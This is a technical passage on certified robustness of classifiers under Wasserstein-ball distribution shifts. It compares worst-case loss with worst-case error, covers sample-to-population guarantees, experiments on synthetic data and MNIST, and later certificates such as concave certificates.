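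Worst-case loss can even rank two classifiers in the wrong order. In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) prove that worst-case loss and worst-case error are guaranteed to rank classifiers in the same order only if the loss is a positive multiple of the 0–1 loss plus a constant for each label. Cross-entropy isn't of this form. They also show that, at any positive budget, a classifier whose worst-case error is close to 100% can have a lower worst-case cross-entropy than one that never errs.

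Worst-case error and worst-case mean loss can rank two classifiers in opposite orders. Suppose every label is +1. Classifier A gives every possible input a margin of 0.01, so no attack can make it err, but its loss is 0.688 everywhere. Classifier B gives a margin of −0.01 in a region that contains 90% of the data, and a margin of 10 around the remaining 10%, which lies at a distance of 10 from that region. With ρ = 1, the attacker can move only a further 1% of the data into the region where B errs. B's worst-case error is then 91%, but its worst-case mean loss is 0.635, lower than A's. Le and colleagues also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks for which the two measures gave opposite rankings, although they had to estimate both measures with attacks.

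The certifier can avoid both problems by applying the dataset bound to the 0–1 loss itself. An optimal attacker then flips the inputs nearest to the boundary first, so the worst-case error depends only on how far each input is from being misclassified. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues, 2021) uses the duality this way to study linear classifiers on two classes with bell-shaped distributions.

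Suppose, for example, that the signed distances of the inputs from the boundary follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. The clean error rate is 2.3%. Moving every correctly classified input within a distance of 1 across the boundary takes a budget of ρ = 0.062 and raises the error rate to 15.9%. An attacker who may move each input by at most √0.062 ≈ 0.25 can raise it to only 4.0%.

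The exact distances are rarely available for a neural network, but certified radii for single inputs can take their place. If each true distance is at least the certified radius, then the penalty for flipping inputs is at least what the radii imply, and the error rate computed from the radii is a proven upper limit for the dataset. Adversarial examples found by a search give a lower limit.

Le and colleagues improve the lower limit with a two-stage attack. It first searches for misclassified points close to each input, then computes how to divide the mass among them, and it can send only part of an input's mass across the boundary. With a budget on the average squared distance, this attack reduced accuracy more than the existing attacks they tried on every network they tested.

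### From the sample to the population

So far P has been a dataset, but a designer usually wants a guarantee for the population the data come from. The derivation above also applies to the population, so the two guarantees differ only in whether φ is averaged over the sample or the population.

Sinha and colleagues assume that the loss ℓ lies between −M and M. φ is at least ℓ and at most the largest possible loss, so it lies in the same range. Changing one of n training inputs then changes the average of φ by at most 2M/n, and standard concentration results limit how far a sample average with this property strays from the population average.

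Training chooses the classifier by looking at the sample, so the limit has to hold for all classifiers that training might have produced. The theorem measures their variety with a covering number, which is the number of loss functions needed to have one within a given distance of every loss function in the family. With probability at least 1 − e^(−t), for every classifier in the family and all ρ and λ at once, the population's worst-case loss at budget ρ is at most

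λρ + (average of φ over the sample) + e_n(t).

The error term e_n(t) has one part that depends on the covering number and another that is proportional to M√(t/n).

The covering part grows roughly as √(d/n) for a family with d parameters and n training examples, if the loss changes at a bounded rate as the parameters change. A network with ten million parameters and 50,000 training images has √(d/n) ≈ 14 before any constants, and a limit of 14 on cross-entropy is too loose to be useful. The guarantee improves as the sample grows, but Sinha and colleagues warn that the dependence on covering numbers and dimension may make these bounds too large for practical use where security is critical.

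A similar result holds for the budget ρ̂, the mean squared distance that the attack moves the training points. When λ is above the curvature threshold, ρ̂ approaches its population value uniformly over all classifiers, again at a rate of about √(d/n). The curvature condition matters because it prevents the attack from jumping when the classifier's parameters change slightly.

Computing the dataset certificate on test data avoids the covering number. The certificate holds for any distribution, including the empirical distribution of the test set, so it bounds the loss on those particular inputs under attack with no statistical error. Sinha and colleagues recommend this use.

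If the designer fixes the classifier and λ before looking at the test inputs, the result also extends to the population, with a small term added to the bound. For a loss between 0 and M, n test inputs and confidence 1 − e^(−t), Hoeffding's inequality gives this term as M√(t/(2n)), regardless of network size. With 10,000 test inputs and 99.9% confidence, it is about 0.019M. The running example's loss is unbounded on the whole line, so M is finite only if the inputs have a bounded range.

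Another approach is to choose ρ so large that the population probably lies within that transport cost of the sample. The certificate then accounts for sampling error without needing a covering number. Kuhn and colleagues describe how ρ can shrink to zero as data accumulate, so that the objective becomes the ordinary average loss. But for images ρ would shrink extremely slowly, at the same n^(−1/m) rate that limits the design of robust classifiers from a sample.

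### The 2017 experiments

Sinha and colleagues used small networks in their experiments, which predate stronger attacks and certificates. In the synthetic experiment with the circular boundary, described earlier, they removed points close to the circle to leave a wide gap between the classes, and they set λ to 2.

About 70% of the remaining points belonged to the inner class, so an attacker could cause the most harm by pushing these points outwards. Training against penalised attacks moved the decision boundary further out than ordinary training or training against fast gradient method attacks. This happened with both ReLUs and exponential linear units, but only exponential linear units gave a symmetric boundary.

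The team also plotted the certificate, computed on the training data, against the worst-case loss on test data. The two were nearly equal at the budget ρ̂, and the certificate was higher at other budgets. The plot leaves out the error term e_n(t), so it doesn't show the bound that the theorem proves for the population. The test losses also came from penalised attacks, so they would be too low wherever those attacks missed the optimum.

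On MNIST, the team trained a convolutional network with exponential linear units at λ ≈ 0.37. The attack may have missed the optimum for the 2% of training images whose objective was not strongly concave. If the objective value it reached was 1 below the optimum on each of these images, the computed certificate would be 0.02 too low. Checking the curvature only at the training images is also approximate, because the proof needs concavity at every input the attacker might choose.

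Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on clean test images. Under projected gradient attacks, all the adversarially trained networks made fewer errors than the ordinary one, and the network trained on penalised attacks made the fewest. This held whether the attacks limited the Euclidean size of the perturbation or the largest change to any pixel, even though training used only Euclidean distance.

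When Sinha and colleagues trained a network for larger attack budgets by using a smaller λ, it still did better against imperceptible attacks than networks trained under a limit on the largest pixel change. But it did worse against large attacks, especially those under the pixel limit. This may be partly due to the mismatch between the two distances and partly to the weaker guarantee at the smaller λ. The team calls efficient certified training against large perturbations an open problem.

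### What a bound on the average leaves open

A certificate for the mean loss does not protect any particular input. If the attacker uses the whole budget on one of n inputs, they can move that input a distance of √(nρ). With 10,000 images and a root-mean-square budget of 0.1, this distance is 10. The average MNIST image has a length of 9.21, so the attacker could erase it. This would change the average loss by at most M/10,000, and the certificate would remain correct.

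A certified mean loss also limits the average loss of any group of inputs, but the limit is weaker for smaller groups. If the loss is never negative, a group that makes up a share q of the data has an average loss of at most the certified mean divided by q. With a certified mean of 0.05, a group with 5% of the data could still have an average loss of 1, which is worse than the 0.693 from giving each of two classes a probability of one half. A certified radius for each input avoids this problem.

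The transport cost determines which changes the certificate covers. Slightly brightening a whole image changes every pixel, so it can move the image far in Euclidean distance even though the image looks almost the same. The certificate also assumes that labels stay fixed, so it doesn't cover a population in which one class becomes more common.

### Later bounds

Several later papers change one part of this approach. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, 2022) certifies accuracy directly instead of the mean loss. The method applies random transformations to the input and gives a lower bound on accuracy for every distribution within a Wasserstein ball, with a transport cost suited to the transformation. The size of the change can vary between inputs, and the transformations include shifts in colour, hue, brightness and saturation, which Euclidean distance measures poorly.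 As with randomised smoothing, the guarantee applies to the randomised classifier, not the original network.

*Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (2022) compares a new certificate with that of Sinha and colleagues on data from a mixture of normal distributions, where the attack shifts every input by the same vector. The older certificate quickly became vacuous as the shift grew, and loosened as the networks became deeper and wider. The new certificate hardly depended on the network, because it uses only the mean and variance of the loss on the original data.

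The comparison favours the new bound in one respect, because the bound measures change by Hellinger distance, which depends on how much two distributions overlap, and two shifted normal distributions always overlap. But if an attacker moves every image in a finite dataset, even slightly, the old and new datasets may have no image in common, and the Hellinger distance is then at its maximum. So the result is good evidence that the older certificate scales badly, but the new bound cannot replace it against attacks on individual inputs.

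*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) removes the need for smoothness. For each input, let Δ(t) be the most that the loss can rise within distance t. For squared-distance transport, the bound comes from the lowest concave function of t² that is nowhere below the largest Δ(t) over all inputs. The value of this function at ρ limits the rise in the mean loss. This holds because the average of a concave function over the squared moves is never more than its value at the average squared move. The loss can have jumps and corners, and K and L need not be finite.

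Chu also criticises the two usual shortcuts. A global slope bound is often far too high. The first-order estimate, which adds G√ρ to the clean loss, isn't an upper limit at all. The running example, with inputs 1 and −1 and ρ = 0.433, bears out both points:

| Method | Figure for the worst mean loss |
|---|---|
| First-order estimate | 1.176 |
| Penalised attack at λ = 0.5 (exact) | 1.213 |
| First-order estimate plus Lρ/2 | 1.230 |
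| Concave certificate | 1.332 |
| Slope bound, K = 1 | 1.471 |

The concave certificate is above the exact value because it treats every input as if it were the most vulnerable one, which here is −1. The penalised attack gives a better answer for this smooth loss. The concave certificate is more useful for losses with corners or very sharp bends, where the penalised problem is not easy for any λ, or only for a huge one.

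Δ(t) is hard to compute because it requires solving the budgeted attack exactly at every input. Chu therefore replaces Δ with an upper estimate that can be built layer by layer, including for attention layers and layer normalisation. In a regression experiment on real data, this estimate gave tighter limits than slope bounds did.
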